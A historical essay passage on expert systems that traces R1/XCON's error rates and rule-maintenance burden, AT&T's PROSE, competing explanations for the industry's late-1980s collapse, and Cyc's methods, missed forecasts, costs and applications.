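In October and November 1979, DEC tested R1 on the 50 most recent orders, and six specialists found 12 mistakes in the results. All were easy to fix, and ten concerned details finer than human configurers normally worked out. McDermott corrected the rules after each batch of ten orders, so the later batches tested a better program. By April 1980, R1 had processed more than 300 further orders, and specialists had rejected only nine of the results, or about 3%. People at DEC expected it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

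Between May and December 1980, however, staff at the plants filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. An engineer at DEC investigated each report, and the causes fell fairly evenly into five groups:

- wrong descriptions of components
- wrong rules
- missing rules
- errors in the order as someone had typed it in
- misunderstandings by the person who filed the report.

The program was at fault only in the first three groups, which together made up about three-fifths of the reports, or roughly 24% of all orders.

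The 3% and the 24% are not strictly comparable, because specialists had judged whether a configuration was acceptable, while plant staff could report anything that looked wrong to them. R1 and its work had also changed. DEC had extended R1 to all its American assembly plants, orders had become more complex, and the rewritten version had replaced the original around midyear. In October, R1 also began to configure a second model, the VAX-11/750. McDermott concluded that R1 had still been "a very inexperienced configurer" when it passed the test, because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

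R1 also had no general way to detect its own mistakes. McDermott had planned for some rules to propose a step and others to check it. He found that the checking was unnecessary as long as the program had enough knowledge to take the right step, and the 1980 rewrite removed about 100 rules that tested whether R1 had reached a goal. But if a rule lacked a condition, R1 applied it anyway and printed a diagram that looked like a correct one. DEC relied on people to catch such errors. At the first plant to use R1, the employee who had configured VAX-11/780 orders by hand became R1's supervisor and examined every diagram.

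### Twelve rules a day

R1's developers had to extend the program as well as correct it. Between June and December 1980, R1 gained about 350 rules. About 100 supplied knowledge that problem reports had shown to be missing. Another 100 planned the layout of equipment in a customer's room, 100 handled special requirements for customers who bought many similar systems, and 50 dealt with incomplete orders as the plants wanted. Perfect interviews in 1979 would not have produced most of these rules, because nobody had yet asked the program to do those things.

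McDermott worried that DEC's managers thought of R1 as a program that would one day be finished. He compared it to a human expert, who keeps learning and making mistakes for as long as they work.

DEC planned a group of 12 people to maintain R1, five of them to work on the rules. Most had no background in AI, and each rule-writer needed about three months to become proficient in OPS5. In *R1 And Beyond* (1984), Polit, who worked on AI at DEC, says the company needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before its own staff could take over. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC later set up a 14-week course for future maintainers, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

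By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year as DEC brought out new products and altered old ones. Wright and colleagues give DEC's estimate as 40–50%, which is about ten to twelve rules a day over 250 working days.

Writing that many rules would not have needed a large staff. McDermott had produced the first 750 in less than one person-year, and at that rate about four people could write 3,100 in a year. But changing an existing system takes longer. When DEC altered a product, the maintainers had to learn about the change, find every rule it affected, and make sure the other rules still worked. They also had no control over the timing, because a program that configures orders is of little use for a new product until someone adds that product.

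Law posed a similar problem. Bench-Capon and Coenen (1992), in *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems*, point out that legislatures amend and repeal laws at irregular and unpredictable intervals. They argue that the resulting maintenance problems limited the use of legal expert systems. When the law changes, a system that advises on tax or welfare benefits can give wrong advice until someone updates its rules.

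### Rules that depend on each other

McDermott's early experience with R1 supported the claim that production rules are self-contained. Changing a rule rarely had bad side effects, and any that did occur usually stayed within one subtask. But he had written most of the program himself, and it had fewer than 800 rules. MYCIN was even smaller, yet people who had not written its rules found them hard to modify.

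*Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) shows in detail how rules come to depend on each other. The system, written in OPS5 like XCON, turned astronomers' observing proposals into the details needed to schedule the telescope. Eight months after it went into operation, its main developer handed it to a colleague who had little experience of it.

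In OPS5, rules share information through a store of facts called working memory. In the Hubble system, one rule finds two exposures that the telescope can take in parallel and records them as a pair to merge. Another rule deletes the record if the first exposure only serves to locate the target. A third marks a recorded pair as unmerged if its exposures use different apertures.

Suppose a maintainer adds the deleting rule to a system that already has the other two. The new rule does not mention the relabelling rule, but if it acts first on a pair that both rules match, it deletes the record and the relabelling rule can no longer apply. Any later rule that looks for unmerged pairs won't find this one either. To foresee this, the maintainer has to know every rule that reads or changes the same kind of record. The Hubble group kept rules with the same purpose in one file, which made it easier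 to find the rule to edit, but not to predict how the edit would affect rules in other files.

Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed drawing a link from one rule to another whenever the first can change a fact that the second depends on. A system with n rules can have up to n² links, and the share that exist measures how entangled the system is. They had not yet built the software to measure this, so they gave no figure for their own system. The number of possible links increases much faster than the number of rules. R1 had 772 rules in early 1980 and XCON had 6,200 in 1987, about eight times as many. If the share of linked pairs had stayed the same, there would have been about 64 times as many links.

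In practice the share probably fell, because R1 divided its work into subtasks and a rule could act only during its own subtask. On average, at most about eight rules could directly follow a given rule. The division did less to limit delayed effects, because a fact recorded in one subtask stayed in working memory. McDermott noted that a typical new fact partly satisfied the conditions of many rules in other subtasks.

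The engine's method of choosing between rules also made them harder to understand. When two rules applied, the engine chose the one that matched more facts, so adding a condition to a rule could give it priority over one that had previously gone first, as well as restricting when it applied. A reader had to work out whether a condition reflected a fact about computers or a programmer's wish to run the rules in a certain order.

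DEC's answer was a new rule language, RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit"). Developers using RIME had to state how a rule contributed to solving the problem, instead of leaving this implicit in its conditions. DEC also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, because no single person could keep up with all of it any more. In 1987 the company was still satisfied with XCON's results, but was rewriting it in RIME because the program was becoming harder and harder to change. As early as 1981, McDermott thought that programs like R1 had to grow piece by piece, that this was likely to leave their knowledge convoluted, and that R1 would probably need more than one rewrite.

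### AT&T's alternative

When AT&T built its own configurator, PROSE, its developers knew about XCON's maintenance costs and expected similar ones. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as quickly as DEC's. The developers started with the DACS IV-2000, a machine for routing digital telephone signals, which had perhaps more than 100,000 possible configurations. PROSE processed its first order in August 1990.

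The developers wrote PROSE's knowledge base in C-Classic, a language for describing objects and the restrictions on them. For example, one kind of shelf in the DACS IV-2000 has seven slots, which signal packs and monitoring packs share. Its description allows from zero to seven of each, and a rule limits the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. If a customer orders two monitoring packs, C-Classic lowers the limit for signal packs to five. A request for six then contradicts the description, and PROSE reports the conflict and leaves the user to decide what to change.

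C-Classic checks the knowledge base in much the same way. When a developer loads a description that contradicts another, the system often flags it at once. In XCON, two badly matched rules could go unnoticed until an order triggered both. PROSE's rules also do less than XCON's. They add restrictions to an object's description, while an XCON rule could overwrite or delete facts that other rules needed. In return, developers had to accept a less expressive language. C-Classic has no general way to say "or" or "not", although Wright and colleagues had met no serious problems because of this and could write small test functions in the general-purpose language C where they needed them.

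Soon after PROSE's release, AT&T made extensive changes to the DACS IV-2000. The developers had to change only the knowledge base, and the sales staff, engineers and customer service clerks who used PROSE all got the new version at the same time. Before PROSE, a manually prepared specification generally took seven to fourteen days to reach the factory, whereas PROSE could send a valid order immediately.

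The people who built PROSE reported these results less than three years after its first order, and they were still expecting most of the benefits they listed. They gave no figures for maintenance effort that could be compared with XCON's. C-Classic's checks could find only contradictions, not missing rules or descriptions that were consistent but wrong. To find those errors, the developers went through the knowledge base with product experts, who often cleared up misunderstandings.

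The developers could not have deduced all of the rules from how the equipment worked. Some rules reflected marketing decisions, and others existed to make a product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. The developers could learn such a rule only from someone who knew about the decision behind it. Wright and colleagues wanted product experts to update the knowledge base themselves, but most were not programmers and knew little or no C-Classic. The tools that would let them do so were still under development in 1993.

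## Did the bottleneck cause the collapse?

The usual explanation for the collapse is the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. At the Computer History Museum's reunion, Edward Feigenbaum recalled asking the president of Fujitsu Laboratories, a strong supporter of AI, in 1987 what message about expert systems to take back to the United States. The president replied, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, names the bottleneck as the main reason expert systems did not become ubiquitous. *Software Memories*, written by a former analyst, blames the difficulty of debugging and maintaining rules, expert systems' inability to benefit from large amounts of data, and the assumption that the rules already existed in specialists' heads.

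Feigenbaum and Gruber had a stake in this explanation, because Feigenbaum had been warning about the bottleneck since 1980 and Gruber wrote a doctoral thesis on it. The bottleneck also can't explain why companies began to fail in 1987, because it was there all along and the industry still grew for years after 1980.

### Cheaper computers

The falling price of ordinary computers fits the timing of the collapse much better. It ruined the makers of Lisp machines, and software companies that had committed to Lisp were in trouble too. In 1987 Palladian charged $136,000 for a program that planned factory operations. Later that year it sold the whole product to Carnegie Group for $30,000, and by 1990 Carnegie Group was selling a PC version for $4,000. Palladian's founder, Philip Cooper, told Phillips that the company had been too tied to Lisp and had not moved off it in time.

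Lisp also made expert systems hard to connect to other software. A company's data usually sat in databases and programs written in other languages, so someone who knew Lisp had to build the links, and Lisp programmers were scarce and expensive. Phillips thinks this is why very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into use. Feigenbaum told the reunion that he had once tried to move IntelliCorp's software from Shell's research group into the company's main computing department. The manager there had struggled to get far less exotic software approved, and thought Feigenbaum was crazy to suggest Lisp.

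But the price of hardware does not explain why the market stopped growing for companies that sold only software for PCs and mainframes. These companies had never depended on Lisp machines. Cheaper computers helped them for a while, as the growth in mainframe shells shows, because customers could run a shell on a machine they already owned. Paul Harmon recalled in 2018 that the PC and mainframe vendors had faded at about the same time as the rest, although his own figures for Cutter Information Corp. suggest that the mainframe vendors lasted a few years longer than the Lisp companies.

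### Managers and business models

Phillips puts much of the blame on the companies' managers. Many founders came from universities, where a working demonstration was enough to satisfy a sponsor, and they were slow to learn that customers wanted a reliable product that solved a problem. Their sales staff spent too much time explaining the merits of forward and backward chaining. The companies also expected a customer's computing department to set up a shell after a little training, although some of the best programmers in American universities had designed these tools for people like themselves. The companies ended up doing much of the work as consultants. Consulting revenue grows only as fast as a company can hire, so investors kept pressing them to return to selling products.

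Feigenbaum blamed the chief executives, including one he had helped to choose. He said the companies attracted second- and third-tier managers because AI was little known in the early 1980s, and that IntelliCorp went through five chief executives. Peter Friedland, one of IntelliCorp's founders, thought any of the companies would still exist if it had found someone as good as Larry Ellison, who built up the database company Oracle.

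Harmon objected that the people selling shells for PCs and mainframes were not academics, and their businesses faded too. The reunion's moderator, Burt Grad, pointed out that most companies in a new industry disappear while the industry itself grows. In desktop publishing, he said, only Adobe survived, but the market still became large. Bad managers can ruin four companies, but other companies can then take over the customers. No one built a large expert systems business that way.

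Some of the mistakes on Phillips's list also look like results of the bottleneck. The vendors underestimated how much work it took to fill a shell with knowledge. Better managers would have planned for that work, but they would still have needed to get it done. Reid Smith, who had worked on expert systems at the oil-services company Schlumberger, suggested that the shells hadn't helped much with the hardest part, getting the knowledge. Feigenbaum agreed: "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Phillips's advice was to sell finished applications for a single industry, with the knowledge already inside. Palladian did this and still failed. Phillips thinks this may have been because it used academic knowledge instead of the industry's own.

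Friedland had a good reply to the claim that the labour was too expensive. Companies that spend $1 billion on SAP's software, he said, spend another three or four billion installing it. Buyers of expert systems got a month's training course, and he thought the vendors should have insisted on much more help. So a software business can survive very high installation costs. SAP may have managed this because companies' accounts and payrolls are fairly similar, so it can write most of its software once and sell it many times. The rules in an expert system often came from one company's specialists and were of little use to the next customer, so the vendor had to start again.

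Japan's experience is a rough test of the management explanation. In 1994 the Stanford University News Service reported Feigenbaum's impressions after he had chaired a panel on expert systems there. He saw few barriers to introducing them and said Japanese companies "just do it without endless analysis and discussion". One of them, Sekisui, estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year. If cautious customers had been the main obstacle, expert systems should have gone much further in Japan, yet a Japanese executive had told Feigenbaum that the knowledge was too hard to get. This evidence is weak because both the executive's remark and the impressions of Japan come from Feigenbaum.

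### Promises and defence money

In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million. Bobrow and colleagues had warned of unrealistic expectations in 1986, and some reports of success were premature. When Ovum looked closely at banks and other financial companies in mid-1987, it often found that expert systems described as operational were still on trial.

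Promises on this scale explain why so many companies bought tools without a clear use for them, and why the press turned against the industry so sharply. They don't explain why sales didn't recover once expectations had come down. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed organisations in the UK and found that they made very little use of the available technology, often only for routine work. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* gives a more positive picture, with records of 440 expert systems in use and 97% of the papers about them published since 1986. But people tend to publish when a system is new and working, so these records are poor evidence that companies kept their expert systems, even though they are good evidence that many companies put them into use.

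Cuts in defence spending hurt companies that had relied on government contracts. According to Phillips, the companies with the closest links to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon won the big early government deals, and later found it harder to live on corporate customers alone. Brad Allen of Inference recalled that his company was earning a million dollars a month one month after its product shipped. He called this an illusion because the buyers were early adopters who, after trying the software, decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves.

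The cuts help explain why the Gang of Four got into trouble when they did, but they were not always fatal. Carnegie Group laid off a fifth of its staff after losing its defence business, but was growing again by 1994. Defence funding for AI did not stop completely either. Brian McCune of Advanced Decision Systems recalled a discussion in 1989 about whether to end it. He said the officials kept it going after hearing that one logistics application had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI. Defence cuts also cannot explain why companies with no defence contracts stopped using systems they had already paid for.

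### Expert systems and relational databases

In Communications of the ACM, Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store facts in linked tables. Both began as ideas that many people thought impractical. Researchers then built impressive prototypes of both; the database prototypes came from IBM and the University of California, Berkeley. Researchers in both fields won Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science, and start-ups with close links to universities brought both technologies to market. Relational databases became standard infrastructure for corporate data, and Oracle became one of the most successful companies in the world.

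This comparison weakens several of the rival explanations. The database companies also had academic connections, were young, and sold a new kind of software in the 1980s. According to Haigh, they differed in the staff their customers needed. Companies that had bought expert systems to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that, especially as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages. *Knowledge Acquisition* similarly argues that databases, being tables of facts, are far easier to build and maintain than systems that reason.

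Several people at the reunion had other explanations. Denny Brown of Teknowledge pointed out that databases had a common language, SQL, while every shell was different. McCune thought an industry agrees on standards only after it has succeeded. He also noted that databases replaced systems every company already had, and expert systems were a long way from doing that. Harmon said there had never been much of a market. The idea that every company should be running several expert systems "hasn't panned out", he said, and in thirty years the demand had not appeared. Friedland and Doug Lenat, the founder of the Cyc project, disagreed.

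Weak demand is the most serious alternative explanation to the bottleneck, but the two are hard to tell apart because demand for expert systems depends on what they cost. Many companies might pay the price of an ordinary program for a copy of their best specialist's judgement, but few would pay for a permanent team of knowledge engineers. Harmon's observation would be true whether companies had few suitable problems or had plenty but the rules cost too much, and comparing just two technologies can't show which was the case.

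### What happened to the systems themselves

The fate of the vendors is indirect evidence. If the bottleneck mattered, it should also have affected the expert systems that companies had already built. In *Early Expert-Systems*, Gill (1995) traced by telephone an important subset of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most of them had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive.

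Gill found that most of the short-lived systems had not failed technically or economically. The main reasons were managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the people who had developed it.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organisation's priorities changed.

The survey is the best evidence on how long the systems lasted, but if the catalogue overstated use as much as the reports that Ovum checked, some of its systems may never have been in full use. It is also hard to say whether a survival rate of one in three is low without knowing what share of ordinary business programs from 1987 were still running in 1992.

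Some of Gill's findings seem to count against the bottleneck. Changed priorities and reluctant users have little to do with the difficulty of acquiring knowledge. Nokia, for example, used a program called DXCON to configure several hundred deliveries of telephone exchanges, and stopped in about 1997 because its exchange business was shrinking. But losing developers and failing to maintain a system could be forms of the same bottleneck, since a company needs someone to add new knowledge after the system is built.

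*Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) describes a case in which both happened. Mary Kay Cosmetics wanted packaging that would not discolour its products or leak. Graduate students at the University of North Texas built a prototype for free, then a working version for an $11,000 grant. It had just over 40 rules, although one member of the packaging team had expected about 500. The system cut about four weeks from a process that had taken six or more, and the company reported no design flaws in the packages developed with it. The team stopped meeting to design packages and met only to approve the program's recommendations.

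Then the director of package design, who had championed the system, left the company. Mary Kay had trained nobody to maintain it, had hardly involved its computing department, and had not kept in touch with the university. When the team needed new rules, no one could add them, so the team went back to its old way of working. Vedder and colleagues blame management, and they are largely right. Getting the knowledge had taken little effort, and one trained employee could probably have maintained the system's only forty rules. Even so, the program became useless because the team's needs changed and the company had no way to update the rules.

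The bottleneck explanation fits larger systems better. In *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002) looked back at eight systems they had helped to develop at Nokia, including DXCON. They thought that knowledge bases cost even more to maintain than ordinary software, partly because a small change to a rule can require retesting the whole program. With RFT, a program for designing radio circuits, they found it fairly easy to build a prototype from engineers' design rules but hard to keep the rules up to date.

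MATIAS assessed farm loans for a Finnish bank using a few thousand rules. Most of the knowledge in those rules already existed in written policies and regulations. The developers therefore needed to learn far less from interviews than McDermott had for XCON, but they still had difficulty maintaining the rules.

Other studies also attribute the success of expert systems to both management and knowledge. In *Exploring the factors associated with expert systems success*, Yoon, Guimaraes and O'Neal (1995) recommend managing users' expectations and choosing better specialists to learn from. Nurminen and colleagues cite a study of 130 mostly very small systems at the chemical company DuPont, which found that the importance of the problem and the characteristics of the developers affected success, but found no support for an effect of management backing. That fits Gill's point about developers better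 than it fits Vedder and colleagues' emphasis on a champion.

Gill's list only partly supports the bottleneck explanation, because any program suffers when its developers leave. But an expert system in a changing field suffered more, since it constantly needed new rules and few people could write them.

### The test from cheap hardware

The rival explanations differ most clearly over what should have happened next. If expensive computers or a shortage of money had been the main limit, expert systems should have revived when computers became cheap and investors returned to AI. In another session of the Computer History Museum's reunion, Smith put the increase in computing power at "four orders of magnitude", or about ten thousand times, and the increase was much larger on specialised chips. Investment returned in the 2010s, but the expert systems industry did not recover.

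Nokia's systems give a small version of the same test, because several began on expensive machines or specialised software and later moved to ordinary computers.

| System | Began as | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| RFT (radio circuits) | Lisp program on an expensive workstation | The graphical interface survived on Windows |
| Nokia Planner (project planning) | Lisp prototype | Became a Windows program, but users mostly arranged tasks by hand |
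| CabCon (cable design) | Prototypes in three different shells | Rewritten in C, but its rules could not produce enough kinds of cable |
| NICAD (plant design) | KEE, IntelliCorp's shell | Moved to Windows and kept its calculation rules |

Cheap hardware helped these programs reach more users. The parts that lasted were mostly the graphical interfaces, along with the formulas that NICAD's developers had attached to individual components such as pipes and valves. Of the eight systems, only MATIAS had general if-then rules that worked well in regular use. Nurminen and colleagues were judging their own work and had picked systems they considered successful, so the sample is, if anything, favourable.

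A reader's comment on Software Memories shows why faster computers would not have been enough. The commenter worked in the mid-1990s for a company that diagnosed faults in computer networks, and some of its competitors used expert systems. These reportedly could handle only a couple of network changes per second, and gave absurd answers to problems slightly beyond their knowledge base. The commenter was describing competitors, so the account may be unfair. Later computers could have fixed the slowness, but fixing the absurd answers would have taken more rules, and so more of the specialists' time.

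This is why the bottleneck, rather than the price of hardware, predicts what happened. A faster computer does not help a specialist explain a rule any faster. Feigenbaum said that his group had wanted "a gold bar" from a doctor, meaning expertise that already included the rules of good judgement, whereas newer systems collect "gold dust" from huge numbers of labelled examples. PUFF, the program for lung tests, had used about 215 cases, with a doctor's explanation of each diagnosis. Methods that learn from examples can use extra computing power to perform better, which hand-written rules mostly can't do.

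The test shows that hardware and money did not keep expert systems down in the long run, but they could still have started the collapse, and the dates suggest that they did. Cheap workstations and defence cuts best explain why the trouble began in 1987, and inflated promises made the fall worse. The bottleneck better explains why no recovery followed, but the test doesn't prove this, because weak demand could also be the reason.

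Another possible explanation is that people lost interest. Peter Hart, who founded an expert systems company called Syntelligence, said at the reunion that what the company had learned never got back to the universities after it was sold. New students did not learn the methods, and others had to reinvent them. Expert systems may therefore have failed to return because too few people studied them, even if the method was good.

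Neural networks are a reason to doubt that being out of fashion fully explains why expert systems did not return. They were deeply unfashionable too. Haigh quotes a standard AI textbook of 1983 that dismissed them in two sentences, saying that no such attempt had met "with any degree of success". Researchers carried on under other names, such as pattern recognition, and the method returned once computing was cheap enough and data had improved enough. This is only one comparison, however, and the success of neural networks also affected the prospects of expert systems. By the 2010s it had given investors something better to fund, so nobody found out what the same money would have done for hand-written rules. The failure of expert systems to revive shows that they were a worse investment than learning from data, but it does not show that they could not have been improved.

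Whether expert systems were revived also depends partly on what they are called, since companies kept using rule engines inside ordinary software. A fairer test would be a project, like the one Lenat started in 1984, that kept paying people to write down knowledge by hand for decades while computers became thousands of times cheaper.

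## Did anyone get past the bottleneck by building knowledge by hand?

Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, was the largest attempt to overcome the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck by building knowledge by hand. Lenat wanted to write down enough common sense that a machine could learn the rest by reading. Other researchers aimed only to help specialists and knowledge engineers write rules faster.

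### Tools for writing rules

Randall Davis, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote TEIRESIAS in the mid-1970s so that physicians could correct MYCIN's rules themselves. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, TEIRESIAS led the physician back through the chain of rules to the faulty or missing one, and the physician typed a correction in simple English. The program then compared the new rule with existing rules for similar conclusions. If most of those rules had a condition about where the culture came from and the new one didn't, TEIRESIAS suggested adding one. This could catch some of the obvious conditions that specialists forget to mention, but only if the knowledge base already had enough similar rules.

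In the 1980s John McDermott, who wrote R1, worked with Sandra Marcus on SALT, a tool for building programs that draft a design and then repair it. A specialist entered how to calculate each value, what limits the values had to respect, and what to change when a value broke a limit. SALT turned these entries into OPS5 rules and flagged gaps, such as a limit with no remedy. It produced most of the rules in VT, a program that designed elevators for Westinghouse.

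Researchers led from the University of Amsterdam developed the European method, KADS. Before writing any rules, a knowledge engineer using KADS described how specialists solve the problem. Diagnosing a patient and diagnosing a car involve similar steps, so KADS included ready-made outlines for common tasks. An engineer using the outline for diagnosis would ask about symptoms, possible causes and tests, but the answers still had to come from a specialist.

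According to *Knowledge Acquisition*, Tom Gruber's 1989 thesis presented a program that tracked specialists' decisions as they worked through a case and prompted them to justify each one. In one experiment, a cardiac surgeon used it to explain how to treat a patient with signs of heart disease. The program already had to contain a good deal of knowledge about diagnosis to do this.

Interest in such tools was strong. Gaines, in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, recalls planning a workshop on knowledge acquisition for about 40 specialists in 1986 and receiving 120 papers and more than 400 requests to attend. By 2000 the series had run to 30 meetings and over 1,000 papers. The tools saved programming time and caught some omissions, and VT shows that at least one of them worked on an industrial problem. But they did little to make the second field less work than the first. A knowledge engineer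 who had used SALT for elevators had to collect a new set of formulas and remedies for the next product.

### Lenat's argument

Lenat became known in the 1970s for AM, a program that made discoveries in mathematics. It started with 115 concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers before it ran out of interesting things to try. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise its own rules of thumb, but eventually had the same problem. Lenat concluded that programs learn by extending the knowledge they already have, and that AM and EURISKO had too little of it.

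*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) applied the same idea to expert systems. When a specialist's knowledge doesn't fit a case, the specialist falls back on more general knowledge, which an expert system does not have. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a later paper on Cyc, illustrates this with a skin disease program whose rules are useless outside their field. The program could diagnose measles in a car with rust spots unless someone had entered the fact that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

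A large store of general knowledge was supposed to relieve the bottleneck as well as the brittleness. Lenat and colleagues wrote, "the more we know, the more we can learn." A person adding an article on Britannia metal could copy the entry for pewter, a similar alloy, and change the details. The program would later do part of this itself by analogy. If it had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, and had already matched bacteria to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons, it could propose a medical version of the rule and make most of the substitutions. In what Lenat called priming the pump, people would enter knowledge by hand until the program had enough to begin understanding ordinary text, and they would then no longer have to type everything in.

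Under the plan, a small team would first encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, chosen to be as different as possible. A staff of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 99% between 1988 and 1993 by copying and editing. The encyclopedia had about 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long. Lenat and colleagues allowed a day for each paragraph, which at 200 working days a year gives their estimate of 150 person-years.

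In the autumn of 1985, an average article needed dozens of new entries for common-sense concepts. They predicted that the number would fall to about 0.1 per article after the first few thousand articles. If it did not, they wrote, the store of common sense might keep "exploding" in size, and they would need new ways to organize it.

### How the team wrote down common sense

The first article was a three-sentence entry on coke, the fuel made from coal. Cyc at first stored knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots for properties. The team filled in slots including colour (gray), hardness (high) and porosity (high). When they tried to answer questions from the frame, they noticed that coke is hard for a solid fuel but soft compared with steel, so they changed the hardness slot to record what coke was being compared with.

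The team then wrote down what the article assumed its readers knew, such as that each half of a broken piece of coke is still a piece of coke, and that people run an industrial process because they value its products more than what goes into it. Explaining one such fact required others, but the team found that the explanations usually ended quite soon, in everyday physics and human motives.

The computer scientist John McCarthy suggested a pair of sentences that needed more work: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington was alive and heard the news. To infer this, a program needs to know that people react only to events they are aware of, that news of famous people's deaths spreads, and that Wellington had a particular interest in Napoleon. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, Wellington would probably never have heard about it.

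The team soon decided that what encyclopedias leave out was more important than what they contain. It also outgrew frames. As Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, explains, frames were awkward for statements about three things at once, such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", and for statements about what someone believes or wants. Cyc moved to a language based on formal logic, called CycL. Two simplified assertions look like this:

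`(isa Socrates Human)`

`(implies (isa ?X Human) (mortal ?X))`

The symbol `?X` can stand for anything, so the inference engine can conclude that Socrates is mortal. Each event also gets its own name. To record that John gave Mary a book, an ontologist (Cyc's term for a knowledge engineer) creates an object for the event and adds separate assertions for the giver, the recipient and the book. Anyone can later add a date or place without rewriting the other assertions.

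Almost every common-sense assertion has exceptions. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is false in total darkness, when you can't see their noses, and during heart surgery, when you can see the patient's heart. The team originally put all its assertions into one pool, where such statements contradicted each other. It then divided them into contexts, each with its own assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that the people are awake and healthy. An assertion can move from one context to another only if any assumptions the two don't share are added to it.

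The team also gave up certainty factors like MYCIN's. Dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, and small differences between the numbers could decide which rule won. Instead, the team treated most assertions as true by default. If two conflicted, the engine compared the arguments on each side, sometimes using a further assertion that one was more likely than the other.

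Contexts solved a real problem, but they made entering knowledge harder. By 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000, and a trained ontologist could need several minutes just to choose the right one. The size of the knowledge base also slowed reasoning. Cyc's developers wrote over 1,100 specialised reasoning modules, each quick at one type of problem, and in 2010 they switched off the most general one because the system ran faster without it.

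### Completion dates

Lenat repeatedly gave dates by which Cyc would begin to learn for itself or become generally useful.

| Forecast made | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | A whole desk encyclopedia encoded within about ten years | The team dropped the article-by-article plan |
| 1991 | About 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, after which reading would be quicker than entry by hand | About 1 million assertions by 1995 |
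| 1995 | Great progress in learning and reading within ten years | In 2005 Lenat thought widespread use could take another twenty years |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, and all recorded human knowledge by 2011 | About 15 million assertions in 2015 |

In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers thought it was ready for commercial use. By then Lenat was saying that the general knowledge base was essentially done and that mostly specialist knowledge remained to be added. Cyc still had not begun to teach itself by reading.

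Alongside the 1995 forecast, Lenat wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had started the project because they saw no alternative, "knowing we had little chance of success".

### Size and cost

Published figures for Cyc's cost vary widely. The highest are from Haigh, who writes in Communications of the ACM that MCC, a research consortium of American companies, gave Cyc over $500 million and a staff of 400. The 400 is almost certainly the staff of the whole consortium, since MCC employed about that many people and Lenat had several dozen researchers at most.

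Lenat's own figures rule out a staff of 400. He estimated that Cyc took one person-century of work between 1984 and 1995, an average of about nine people at a time. Four hundred people would have done that much work in three months. If Cyc had cost $500 million by 1995, each person-year would have cost $5 million, so the $500 million is probably a figure for the consortium too.

Cycorp, which took over Cyc in the mid-1990s, says $100 million went into the project in its first decade. This looks high, since other reports put the total at only $60 million by 2002. Liu's *Cyc*, a critical obituary of the project, puts the total at about $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. That comes to $100,000 per person-year, which is believable for a team of programmers and philosophers.

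By 1995 the team had entered about 1 million assertions by hand, using roughly 100,000 concepts. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat*, a 2023 obituary notice, says that the project had produced more than 25 million rules, while Liu and Haigh both give 30 million. Such totals are only a rough guide to the knowledge in Cyc. Lenat called the exact number a red herring, because one assertion that different professions rarely overlap can replace a million like "surgeons are rarely masons".

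### What Cyc was used for

In 1995, Lenat described prototypes that combined information from several sources and found contradictions in databases, such as employees hired before they were born. He also expected Cyc to catch mistakes that spelling checkers miss, such as "sock" written for "dock" in a sentence about resting one's toes on warm wood.

Much of Cycorp's later income came from the American military and intelligence agencies. Its Terrorism Knowledge Base, which ran from 2004 to 2008, covered more than 2,000 individuals and 6,500 attacks. An intelligence analyst with a little training could enter up to 100 assertions an hour by filling in forms. At the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc translated doctors' questions about heart patients into database searches. Banks used it to manage their computer systems and look for insider trading. Cycorp now advertises products for hospital operations and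 supply chains.

The hospital project is the best evidence for Lenat's claim that general knowledge carries over from one field to another. Lenat said in 2019 that the project had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. If so, Cyc had reused general knowledge in a new field, which MYCIN and PUFF never did. But 120,000 assertions is a lot of work for one customer, and more than most complete expert systems contained. The figures also don't show whether the hospital would have got worse answers from an ordinary database program with a good dictionary of medical terms.

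Outsiders had little chance to assess Cyc, which never took part in the public tests that researchers use to compare systems. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, two researchers sympathetic to the approach, noted in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. In 2016, Davis wrote that most AI researchers regarded it as an elaborate failure. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc "a magnificent experiment", but says that he never managed to use it. Liu says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse and finds no evidence that Cyc achieved general intelligence.

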